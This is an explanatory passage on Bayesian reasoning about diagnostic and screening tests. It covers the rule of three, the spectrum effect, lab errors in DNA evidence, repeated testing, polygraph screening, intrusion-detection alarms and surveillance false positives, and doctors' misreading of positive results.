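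Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 uninfected people. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been about −1%.

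## Checking the error rates and testing a second time

A test's false-positive rate is an estimate, like the base rate. Researchers estimate it by giving the test to people without the disease and counting the positives. If they tested too few people, or people unlike the doctor's patients, the true rate may be well above the 5% in her calculation.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose researchers give a new test to 3,000 healthy people and nobody tests positive. The false-positive rate could still be above zero. If it is r, and errors in different people are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives among n people is (1 − r)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

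(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 people the bound is 0.1%, so the researchers can claim only that the error rate is below 0.1%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no disasters. In the published series it examined, no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel, but depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

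The rule requires a large sample when the disease is rare. For the 1-in-1,000 disease, the break-even false-positive rate was about 0.095%. To show with 95% confidence that a test's rate is lower, researchers need to test about 3,150 healthy people and find no false positives. If they find one, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and they need about 5,000 people. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, they need about 315,000 people even with no false positives.

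The cases must also be independent. If researchers test 300 people ten times each, they have 3,000 results, but something in a person's blood may cause a false positive every time. The results then count as only 300 independent cases, and the bound is 1%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting the upper bound into Bayes's theorem out of caution can backfire, and argues for using everything known about the rate instead of a deliberately pessimistic figure. For the 1-in-1,000 disease, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives a posterior of 49%, but 0.1% is close to the worst rate that fits the data. If a doctor begins by treating every possible rate as equally likely, her average estimate after 3,000 results with no false positives is about 0.033%, which gives a posterior of 74%. Using the upper bound would therefore lead her to think a patient is probably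 healthy when the patient is probably ill.

The 74% is also open to dispute, because another standard "uninformative" prior, named after Jeffreys, gives an average error rate of 0.017% and a posterior of 85%. When researchers have seen no errors, the choice between such priors matters a good deal, so they have reason to use real information, such as the record of similar tests.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds also compounds their pessimism. Suppose a test can go wrong in two unrelated ways, and researchers have looked for each in 3,000 cases and found neither. Each error rate then has an upper bound of 0.1%, and adding the two gives 0.2%. But if both rates were 0.1%, the chance of seeing neither error would be 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for each error alone.

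### The spectrum effect

Even a large study can give the wrong rate if it tests the wrong people. In the late 1960s, researchers in Montreal developed a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that seemed specific to cancers of the digestive system. The test looked nearly perfect, detecting CEA in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum and in no healthy people or patients with diseases of other organs.

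LeBel, Deodhar and Brown at the Cleveland Clinic tried an improved version of the test on a wider range of patients and reported the results in 1972 in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*. The test was positive for 46 of 56 patients with colorectal cancer (82%) and for 14 of 18 patients with severe inflammation of the bowel wall (78%), none of whom had any sign of cancer under the microscope. The likelihood ratio between these two groups is 82/78, or about 1.05, so a positive result is almost no evidence of cancer rather than severe inflammation. This comparison matters because a doctor is much more likely to wonder about bowel cancer in someone with a diseased bowel than in a healthy volunteer.

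Eighteen patients is a small group. Another team had found only one positive among 41 patients with colitis, and that patient turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought the results might differ because their own patients were very ill and needed surgery, while most of the other team's were outpatients. If so, the false-positive rate varied even among patients with colitis.

Sensitivity suffered too. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested stored blood from 956 elderly people in an Australian town and followed their health records for four years. Of the 24 people whose records showed a cancer of the kind associated with CEA, only 6 had tested positive. (Some of the tumours may not have existed when the blood was drawn, so this probably understates the sensitivity.)

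Doctors call this variation between groups of patients the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why it arises. Many diseases have no sharp line between sick and healthy, and a test makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases or on people with a different condition that resembles the disease. A study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers leaves out most of these people.

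In their hypothetical example, a family doctor wants to test patients with coughs and colds for bacterial infection, which 10% of them have. A study of hospital patients and healthy-looking controls reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, so a positive result is 78% likely to be correct. A study in the general population reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that probability to 50%. Both calculations use the 10% base rate, so adjusting for it does not correct the overestimate from the first study.

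The false-positive rate can also fall outside the study. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that when a test moves from patients whom doctors already suspect of having the disease to the general population, its specificity typically rises and its sensitivity falls, because fewer of the healthy people have results near the cutoff. How well the study's false-positive rate carries over depends on whether the healthy people in the study resemble those who will take the test.

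Leeflang, Ang and colleagues (2016), in *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, reviewed 78 studies of blood tests for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The false-positive rate was about 5% in studies that used healthy controls, but about 20% in studies that tested a series of patients with suspected Lyme disease. Suppose the test in our running example behaves the same way. The randomly screened patient's posterior is still 1.9%, because the healthy people in a screening programme are mostly like the healthy controls. But for the patient with a rash and a fever, whose prior was 10%, the likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 4.75 and the posterior from 68% to 35%. A doctor therefore has to choose a reference class for the error rates as well as for the base rate.

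Not every test depends so much on the choice of controls. When *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* excluded the studies with obviously unaffected controls, the specificity in the remaining five was still 99%. Those tests look for genetic material from the tuberculosis bacterium, which few other conditions could imitate. But the problem is hard to avoid when a condition is rare, because a study that simply tests everyone will find very few cases. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so uncommon that they had to recruit affected and unaffected children separately, though they knew that this design risks the spectrum effect.

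### Why a tiny false-positive rate may be worth little

Researchers usually measure error rates on samples that a laboratory has labelled and handled correctly. In daily use, people occasionally mislabel or mishandle samples, and for a very accurate test these mistakes can matter more than any other source of error.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, and a test for it never misses a case and has a false-positive rate of one in a million. Among 10 million people, the test gives 100 true positives and 10 false ones, so a positive result is 91% likely to be right. Now suppose that for 1 sample in 1,000, a technician accidentally swaps the patient's blood for a known positive sample that the laboratory keeps for checking its equipment. This adds about 10,000 false positives. Only 100 of the roughly 10,110 positives are now true, so a positive result is about 1% likely to be right.

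In general, if f is the false-positive rate of the test itself and u is the chance of a fault that produces a positive whatever the patient's condition, then

actual false-positive rate = u + (1 − u) × f.

This can never be less than u, so the likelihood ratio can never be more than 1/u. With a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio cannot exceed 1,000, however good the test is:

| False-positive rate of the test itself | Posterior if there are no faults | Posterior if 1 sample in 1,000 is swapped |
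|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 91% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.99% | 1.0% |

The base rate is 1 in 100,000 throughout, and the test never misses a case. Below the second row, improving the chemistry makes almost no difference, and the laboratory would gain more by improving its labelling.

The same arithmetic applies to DNA evidence in court. An expert may testify that the chance of an unrelated person sharing the DNA profile found at a crime scene is one in a billion. That figure covers coincidence only. The laboratory might also report a match by mistake, because someone mislabelled a tube or misread a mixture of two people's DNA. If m is the chance of a coincidental match and e is the chance that the laboratory reports a match between profiles that differ, the likelihood ratio is

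1 / ( m + e × (1 − m) ),

assuming that it never misses a true match. Suppose the police find a suspect by searching a database and have little else against him, so that the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 that the DNA is his. With m at one in a billion, everything depends on e:

| Chance of a mistaken match | Odds that the DNA is the suspect's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
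| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 |

So a jury that hears "one in a billion" and nothing about laboratory errors may think the odds are a million to one when they are closer to even. If other evidence had already made the odds 2 to 1, a match would raise them to about 200 to 1 even with the highest error rate in the table. The error rate matters most when the DNA is nearly all the evidence.

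The relevant e is the chance of only those laboratory mistakes that would make this suspect match. A database search may rule some of these out, since a laboratory that profiled the suspect years earlier can hardly have swapped his sample with the one from the crime scene. The natural way to estimate the chance of the others is to send the laboratory disguised samples whose correct results are known. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 such samples without a single false match to show that e is below 1 in 1,000.

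### What a second positive adds

The simplest remedy for a doubtful positive is to test again. If the errors of the running test are independent from one occasion to the next, each positive multiplies the odds by 19. Two positives raise the odds from 1 to 999 to 361 to 999, which is a probability of 27%. Three raise it to 87%. Of the 99,900 healthy people in a population of 100,000, the first test leaves 4,995 under suspicion, the second about 250 and the third about 12. (Insisting on three positives also loses some sick people. Only 86 of the 100 would test positive every time.)

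Independence is a strong assumption when the same person takes the same test. Suppose that a fifth of the false positives come from something permanent in the blood and recur whenever the person takes the test again. That is 999 people, or 1% of the healthy population. The rest are bad luck, and other healthy people have a 4% chance of a false positive each time. After two tests, 999 + 161 = 1,160 healthy people have tested positive twice, along with 90 sick ones. The probability of disease is 90 in 1,250, or about 7%, and further tests hardly change it:

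| Positives in a row | All errors independent | A fifth of false positives recur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 27% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 87% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 99% | 7.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.7% |

As with a swapped sample, the error persists when the doctor repeats the test. One healthy person in 100 will test positive every time, so no number of repeats can multiply the odds of illness by more than 100. If the prior probability is 1 in 1,000, the probability of illness stays below about 9%.

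The doctor needs the second test's false-positive rate *among healthy people who tested positive on the first*. In this example it is 1,160/4,995, or 23%, so the second positive multiplies the odds by about 4 rather than 19. Researchers can measure this rate by following up people who test positive and retesting those who turn out to be healthy.

A second test is therefore most useful if it goes wrong for different reasons from the first. A repeat CEA test is an example of a poor second test. *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in Whole Serum* reports that researchers rechecked apparent false positives by first treating the blood with acid to extract the antigen. Many samples from patients with alcoholic cirrhosis or an inflamed pancreas were still positive, presumably because they really did contain CEA. Measuring CEA more carefully could not show that these patients had no cancer, but a test for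 the tumour itself might have.

A jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993, partly on a DNA match. The laboratory had failed to separate the attacker's DNA completely from the victim's, and the mixture looked like Durham's genetic type. Anyone who reread the same mixed result would probably have made the same mistake. Later tests, including tests of other parts of the genome, excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

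Using two different kits is not enough if they share a weakness. For Lyme disease, laboratories commonly start with an ELISA, which measures antibodies against the bacterium, and run a second antibody test, the immunoblot, only if the ELISA is positive. If the symptoms leave room for doubt, doctors may give antibiotics only to patients who test positive on both, and they follow up the others or refer them to look for another cause. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors were independent, 1 in 400 uninfected patients would test positive on both.

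Leeflang and colleagues found that two-stage testing did no better than a single test. One study in their review tried four immunoblots on patients who had a suspected Lyme rash and a positive or unclear ELISA. Between 30% and 73% of those without the disease tested positive on the immunoblot, probably because both stages detect antibodies, which some people carry without having the disease. The protocol might still save money, since most patients need only the first test, but a positive immunoblot adds much less evidence than the test's 95% specificity in healthy people would suggest.

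### When every result is positive

In the right-hand column of the table above, the probability of disease falls after the third positive because sick people have a 5% chance of testing negative each time, whereas people with recurring false positives never test negative. After ten tests, only 60 of the 100 sick people still have an unbroken run of positives, compared with all 999 people with recurring false positives.

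Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that this effect can be much stronger. Their main example is a police line-up, in which witnesses try to pick out the person they saw commit a crime. From experiments with staged crimes, they take it that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They also assume that 1 line-up in 100 is biased, for instance because the suspect is the only one who fits the description, and that every witness to a biased line-up then has a 90% chance of choosing him, guilty or not. If the suspect was as likely as not to be guilty beforehand, and all the witnesses pick him, the probability of guilt is:

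| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

The probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. With thirteen unanimous witnesses, it is almost the same as before any of them identified him. Each witness is so unreliable that, in a fair line-up, the chance of all thirteen picking even a guilty man is only about 1 in 4,900. In a biased line-up the chance is about 1 in 4. The unanimous result is therefore strong evidence that the line-up was biased, and a biased line-up provides no evidence about guilt. On the same figures, if ten of the thirteen had picked him and three had not, the probability of guilt would be about 98%.

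Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required the 23 judges in a capital case to acquit any defendant they unanimously found guilty. Using plausible error rates for judges, Gunn and colleagues find that the rule would have reduced false convictions. But the Talmud passage they quote gives a different reason, which is that a sentence must wait until the next day in the hope that new points emerge in the defendant's favour. The statistical justification is therefore largely Gunn and colleagues' own. They concede that judges who talk to each other do not reach independent verdicts.

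The fall to 50% depends on the bias being total. If witnesses to a biased line-up were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty man than an innocent one, the probability of guilt would drop at first and then climb again as more of them agreed, since even weak evidence accumulates. And if line-ups were biased more often against guilty suspects than innocent ones, the bias itself would be some evidence of guilt. The 1% rate of bias is also an assumption, and Gunn and colleagues suspect it is optimistic. With a rate of only 1 in 10,000, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten agreeing witnesses are still slightly less convincing than three.

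Long runs of positives do not always lower confidence. Cryptographers often need to know whether a very large number is prime, and use a test that every prime passes but that a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. A non-prime has at most a 1 in 4^k chance of passing k rounds, and cryptographers sometimes run enough rounds to make that chance less than 1 in 10^38. Since a prime never fails, passing more rounds never makes a number less likely to be prime. However, Gunn and colleagues estimate that a computer left running for a month has about a 2.6 in 10^13 chance of a memory error that makes the program pass every number. After about 21 rounds, such an error is a larger risk than a non-prime passing by chance, and more rounds barely reduce the total risk. The remedy is memory that detects and corrects errors.

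## Deciding whether to act on an alarm: the case of lie-detector screening

A doctor may reasonably order a cheap second test for the randomly screened patient, even though the probability of disease is only 1.9%. How probable the disease must be to justify acting depends on what the doctor would do next and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### The action threshold

Suppose that acting on a true positive brings a benefit b, compared with doing nothing, and that acting on a false positive brings a cost c. If the posterior probability is p, the expected gain from acting is

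p × b − (1 − p) × c.

This is greater than zero when

p > c / (b + c).

If the benefit of acting on a true positive equals the loss from acting on a false one, the threshold is one half, as in the break-even rule. If the benefit is 99 times the loss, the threshold is 1%, and the patient's 1.9% chance of being sick exceeds it. Among 100,000 people screened, acting on every positive gains 99 units for each of the 95 sick people and loses 1 unit for each of the 4,995 healthy ones, a net gain of 4,410. The doctor should therefore act on all 5,090 positives, even though about 98 in 100 of these people will be healthy.

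Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when the posterior odds exceed c/b, or equivalently when there are fewer than b/c false positives per true positive. The test in the running example produces 53 false positives per true positive, and b/c is 99, so acting is worthwhile.

The benefit and the cost belong to a particular response, so a single result can justify one response and not another. With some invented figures for the patient:

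| Response to the positive | Benefit if she is ill, as a multiple of the cost if she is healthy | Threshold | Justified at 1.9%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second blood test | 499 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Biopsy | 99 | 1% | Yes |
| Major surgery | 4 | 20% | No |

A cheap check also produces new evidence, so the doctor can reconsider surgery with a better estimate of the chance of disease. Accusing or dismissing an employee after a failed lie-detector test is much harder to undo than ordering such a check.

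### One lie detector, two populations

A polygraph, or lie detector, records physical responses such as breathing and blood flow while an examiner asks questions. Several US agencies use it to screen their staff for spies. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had to test employees in sensitive jobs, asked for a review of the science. The National Research Council published the review as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The statistician Stephen Fienberg chaired the committee that wrote it.

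The committee imagined giving the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 employees of national security organisations, 10 of them spies. The test has an *accuracy index* of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar has a 90% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person. An index of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The committee thought a polygraph was highly unlikely to reach 0.90 in real screening.

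An agency can choose how suspicious a score must be before it counts as a failure. At one setting the test catches 80% of the guilty, and at a stricter one it catches 20%. In round numbers, the committee's figures imply these results:

| Group and setting | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Share of failures who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 guilty suspects, 80% caught | 4,000 | 800 | 17% |
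| 5,000 guilty suspects, 20% caught | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 10 spies, 80% caught | 8 | 1,600 | 99.5% |
| 10 spies, 20% caught | 2 | 40 | 95% |

A detective who trusts a failed lie-detector test will usually be right, but a security officer who trusts one when screening will almost always be wrong, even with the same machine and examiner.

The committee used a *false positive index* to summarise the problem. The index is the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person who fails, and it equals the prior odds against guilt divided by the likelihood ratio. At the setting where 80% of guilty people fail, about 16% of innocent people also fail, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.16, or 5. The odds against an employee being a spy are 999 to 1, which gives an index of about 200. For the suspects, the odds are even and the index is 0.2.

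The contrast is just as stark with a less accurate test. If the accuracy index is 0.80 and the test detects half of the guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty, while an employee who fails has a 0.4% chance of being a spy.

In an appendix, *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, the committee tabulated the index for tests of different quality. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 50%, improving the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers the false positive index from 545 to 70, a factor of about 8. Raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 lowers it by a factor of about 1,000. These figures come from a simple model of how test scores are distributed. The committee warned against taking them literally but thought any credible model would give the same orders of magnitude.

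The true base rate of spies is probably lower than 1 in 1,000. The committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Others may have escaped detection, but even if there were 10 in all, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 and the index at the 80% setting would be about 2,000. Lesser offences, such as telling a spouse something classified, are surely far more common, so what a failed test means depends on which offence the agency is testing for.

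### Murphy's limit

The psychologist Kevin Murphy, who later sat on the committee, had made the general argument in *Detecting Infrequent Deception* (1987), when American employers and officials were debating routine polygraph screening. He held that the dispute over the polygraph's accuracy was irrelevant to whether to adopt such screening, because detecting rare deception would take far more accuracy than even the most enthusiastic proponents claimed. He showed that the base rate of deception and the share of truthful people who fail are enough to set limits on the use of any test of deception.

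The limit is a general form of the break-even rule. Even if the test catches every liar, a failed test is right with probability t or more only if the share of truthful people who fail is no higher than

base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − t) / t.

| Base rate of deception | Highest false-positive rate if half of failures are to be liars | Highest false-positive rate if 90% are to be liars |
|---|---|---|
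| 10% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.011% |

Murphy called the limits extremely restrictive for base rates below 10%. Under the committee's optimistic assumptions, the polygraph has a false-positive rate of 16% at the 80% setting and does not meet any of them.

Calling the test's accuracy "irrelevant" is right if the agency means to accuse people based on the test, but goes too far if it only means to investigate them further. At 50% sensitivity, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the number of innocent people investigated for each spy found from 232 to 70. An agency willing to investigate 100 innocent people to find one spy should therefore investigate people who fail the more accurate test, but not those who fail the less accurate one.

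### Suspicious and friendly thresholds

The committee called a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most liars and "friendly" if few people fail it. These thresholds apply to the test score, not to the probability of guilt. At a fixed level of accuracy, an agency can fail fewer truthful people only by missing more liars, and vice versa.

Suppose an agency uses the suspicious setting and 1,608 employees fail, 8 of them spies. Investigating them all makes sense only if finding one spy is worth at least 200 investigations of loyal employees. That could well be true if the spy is selling nuclear secrets and the investigation is good enough to find him. Few officials would openly defend dismissing all 1,608, because that would end 200 loyal careers for each spy removed and lose whatever those employees would have done for national security.

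An agency may drift into a harmful response to an alarm without deciding on one. A commission on FBI security headed by William Webster, a former director of the bureau, reported that the CIA had once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. Officially, the officers concerned were only awaiting further checks, which sounds like a mild measure, but they were in "practical suspension", some of them for years, and the effect on morale was devastating.

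The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the agency is screening an applicant or an employee. *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening*, another of the committee's appendices, points out that wrongly rejecting an applicant usually does much less harm than wrongly suspending an employee, whose skills a replacement would have to learn on the job. An agency could therefore reasonably reject an applicant at a probability of guilt that would not justify suspending an employee. An applicant may disagree, especially if she has trained for years for work that few other employers offer.

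Several agencies seemed to have chosen friendly settings, which flag few people. The Department of Defense reported that in 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, 290 people, or 3%, gave significant responses or provided substantive information. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. Such programmes avoid ruining many careers, but they miss most spies. The committee thought that if Hanssen had taken tests like these three times during his 15 years of spying, he would probably have passed until he had done considerable damage, even without trying to beat the machine.

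Passing a friendly test therefore only slightly lowers the probability that an employee is a spy. At the 20% setting in the table, 9,958 employees pass and 8 of them are spies, so the probability falls from 10 in 10,000 before the test to about 8 in 10,000 after a pass. Yet in meetings with officials from several agencies, the committee found a widespread belief that someone who passes has been "cleared". It thought this belief might be a more serious danger than the false positives, because officials who hold it may relax other precautions.

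### Deterrence and what the committee recommended

A test that catches few spies may still deter spying or prompt confessions. The committee thought the polygraph probably had some use of this kind, but it found no direct scientific evidence of how much. It pointed out that any such effect depends on what people believe about the machine, and it knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a polygraph examiner than to an interrogator with an inert machine they believe is a polygraph.

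Deterrence counts in favour of running the programme, but it is no reason to dismiss an employee who fails, because it does not make her any more likely to be a spy. The two decisions are hard to separate, though, because a test probably deters people only if they expect failing it to have serious consequences.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. The Department of Energy would either falsely judge too many loyal employees deceptive or miss too many major threats, and the committee found both unacceptable. In *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), which announced the findings, Fienberg said that national security was too important to leave to "such a blunt instrument". The committee called for research on better methods and more attention to security measures other than screening, such as controlling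 access to classified material. It did not condemn the polygraph in criminal investigations, where tests about a specific event do well above chance, though far from perfectly.

The committee agreed with Webster's commission that no agency should punish anyone on polygraph results alone. It disagreed with the commission's claim that testing only the staff who pose the greatest risk would minimise the risk of false positives. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives, the committee replied, but each positive result is still just as likely to be false. That is correct if spies are as common in the smaller group as in the larger one. If they are more common among people with access to the best secrets, testing only those people raises the base rate and makes each positive result somewhat more credible.

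The committee declined to quantify the benefits and drawbacks. It thought the evidence was too weak to estimate many of the quantities involved, and that there was no scientific way to measure low morale at a laboratory and a slightly better chance of catching a saboteur on a common scale. This is a problem for the action threshold, which requires that comparison. But according to the appendix on decision analysis, leaving such choices to specialists can keep outdated policies in place, and professionals may come to place too much faith in what they do.

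The false positive index avoids part of the difficulty because nobody has to calculate b/c in advance. If the index shows that a policy means investigating 200 innocent people for each spy, an official can say whether that is acceptable. The committee similarly suggested asking which combinations of sensitivity and false positive index would be acceptable for the purpose at hand.

### Alarms that never stop

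Computers now do much of this kind of screening, including some attempts at lie detection. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the committee's reasoning to iBorderCtrl, a project to detect lies automatically at the European Union's borders. *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* (2019) uses a theoretical argument and a real data set to show that evaluations that leave out the base rate exaggerate how useful such systems are, especially when few people are lying.

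A detector that runs all day examines far more cases than an annual polygraph does. Its positive results are usually called alarms. Stefan Axelsson worked through an early example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about software that looks for break-ins to a computer network. He assumed a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions a day that each affect 10 records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 50,000.

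| False-alarm rate per record | Share of intrusion records detected | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% |

A higher false-alarm rate sharply lowers the share of alarms that are real, while detecting fewer intrusions hardly changes it. If each group of 10 records counts as one event, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 events produces about 100 false alarms a day alongside the 2 real ones.

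By the action threshold, a security officer should still check all 102 alarms if stopping an intrusion is worth more than 50 wasted checks. But Axelsson thought a long run of false alarms would teach her to ignore them all, even if she had time to check every one. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested to him that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

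This matters for the threshold because the formula treats b as fixed. If the officer looks properly at only one alarm in ten, the site will stop about one intrusion in ten, even if the software detects them all. Each extra false alarm takes time to check and also makes the officer less likely to respond to the next true one. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson mentions an old rule among security specialists that the best time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when the staff are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

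Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would write more records without a matching rise in attacks. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) returned to his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and urged researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

### Matching any 15 of 1,000 attributes

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows why a surveillance system can raise false alarms even if it requires many coincidences before flagging someone. His example is a system that checks each person against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having been at a certain place or made a certain kind of payment. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, independently of the others. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

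The chance that an innocent person matches 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose those 15. An innocent person matches 5 on average and has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of matching 15 or more. In a city of a million innocent people, the system will flag about 226 of them. If the city also contains 10 real targets and the system flags every one, about 4% of its alerts are true. An alert might therefore justify a discreet look at the person's records, but it would hardly justify an arrest.

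Pollanen contrasts this with searching a DNA database, where he puts the chance of a coincidental match at about 1 in 10^12. A search of a million profiles would then produce almost no false matches, so a match keeps its force. (The comparison leaves out laboratory errors.)

His own example does not support his argument that beyond a certain scale, no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. If the system required 20 matches instead of 15, the same model predicts fewer than one false alert in a million people. The system would then miss real targets who match only 15 to 19 attributes. How many it would miss depends on how many attributes real targets match, which the model does not specify.

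Pollanen's case is stronger when the amount of data grows but the threshold stays the same. If the system monitors 2,000 attributes and still flags anyone with 15 matches, an innocent person will match 10 on average, and the number of false alerts in the city will rise from 226 to about 83,000. Real attributes are also correlated, which makes very high counts more common than the model predicts. For example, someone who often visits one suspicious street will probably visit the next one too. In census data on about 30,000 people, with 15 attributes standing in for suspicious ones, Pollanen found that 5.9% matched six or more, while the model predicted 3.7%. He has not tested the model on a working surveillance system, because the data are usually secret or proprietary.

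False alerts also fall unevenly. Pollanen describes two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, where a system checks every resident against 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least three. Residents of the first neighbourhood have a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute. In the second, which is under heavier surveillance, the chance is 2%. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, so quadrupling the chance of matching each attribute produces about 23 times as many false alerts.

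An alert is also much weaker evidence in the second neighbourhood. Even if the system flags every real target, an alert multiplies the odds that someone is a target by about 70 in the first neighbourhood and by only about 3 in the second. Police who treat all alerts alike will therefore act on far weaker evidence against people in the second. They could require more matches there, but Pollanen objects that this only makes the unequal surveillance part of the rules, and that the remedy is to watch both neighbourhoods equally. For an officer who has to decide today whether to knock on a door, though, the action threshold supports the higher requirement.

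## How people misread positive results and what helps

An action threshold is useful only if the probability you compare with it is roughly correct. When researchers asked doctors about tests like the running example, most gave a probability that was far too high, often almost 50 times the correct value.

### The Harvard question and the taxicabs

In the 1978 Harvard survey whose wording Wendell criticised, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys stopped people in the hallways of four teaching hospitals and asked them about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. If you know nothing about a person's symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease after a positive result? According to Boumans, 20 medical students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior doctors replied. Only 11 of the 60 gave the correct answer of 2%. Another 27 said 95%, and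 the average answer was 56%.

In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) put the same question to 61 people. Fourteen answered correctly, and 95% was again the most common answer. With samples this small, the rise from 18% to 23% correct could easily be due to chance. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* gives the results by group: 2 of the 10 students and 6 of the 25 senior doctors answered correctly, so experience seems to have helped little, if at all.

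The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern outside medicine. In their taxicab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness who gets each colour right 80% of the time says it was Blue. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones "Blue", along with 17 of the 85 Green ones, so the probability that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy.

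People can use a base rate when they see why it matters. In another version of the problem, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, but the typical answer was closer to the correct one, presumably because people inferred that Green drivers were careless.

### Does the wording excuse the answers?

The Harvard question does not give the test's sensitivity, so it has no single exact answer. But no sensitivity would make 95% correct. The answer is highest, at about 2%, when sensitivity is 100%, and it falls to about 1% if the test misses half of all cases.

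In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) told 553 American primary-care practitioners, most of them doctors, that the test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was still 95%.

Wendell offers a better excuse for answering 95%. The question leaves out how the person came to take the test, and 95% would be right if half of the people tested were ill. However, Morgan and colleagues also asked for the chance of disease after a *negative* result, and the median answer was 5%. This test never misses a case, so the right answer is zero for any prior below 100%, and Wendell's excuse does not apply to this mistake.

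Cosmides and Tooby (1996) tested different wordings of the question on groups of 25 Stanford students. With the original wording, 12% answered correctly and 56% answered 95%. When the question stated the sensitivity and explained what a false positive is, 36% were correct and 32% answered 95%. Adding that a lottery had picked the people for testing did not clearly help. With that addition, 28% to 48% were correct, depending on how generously misplaced decimal points are scored, and 16% answered 95%.

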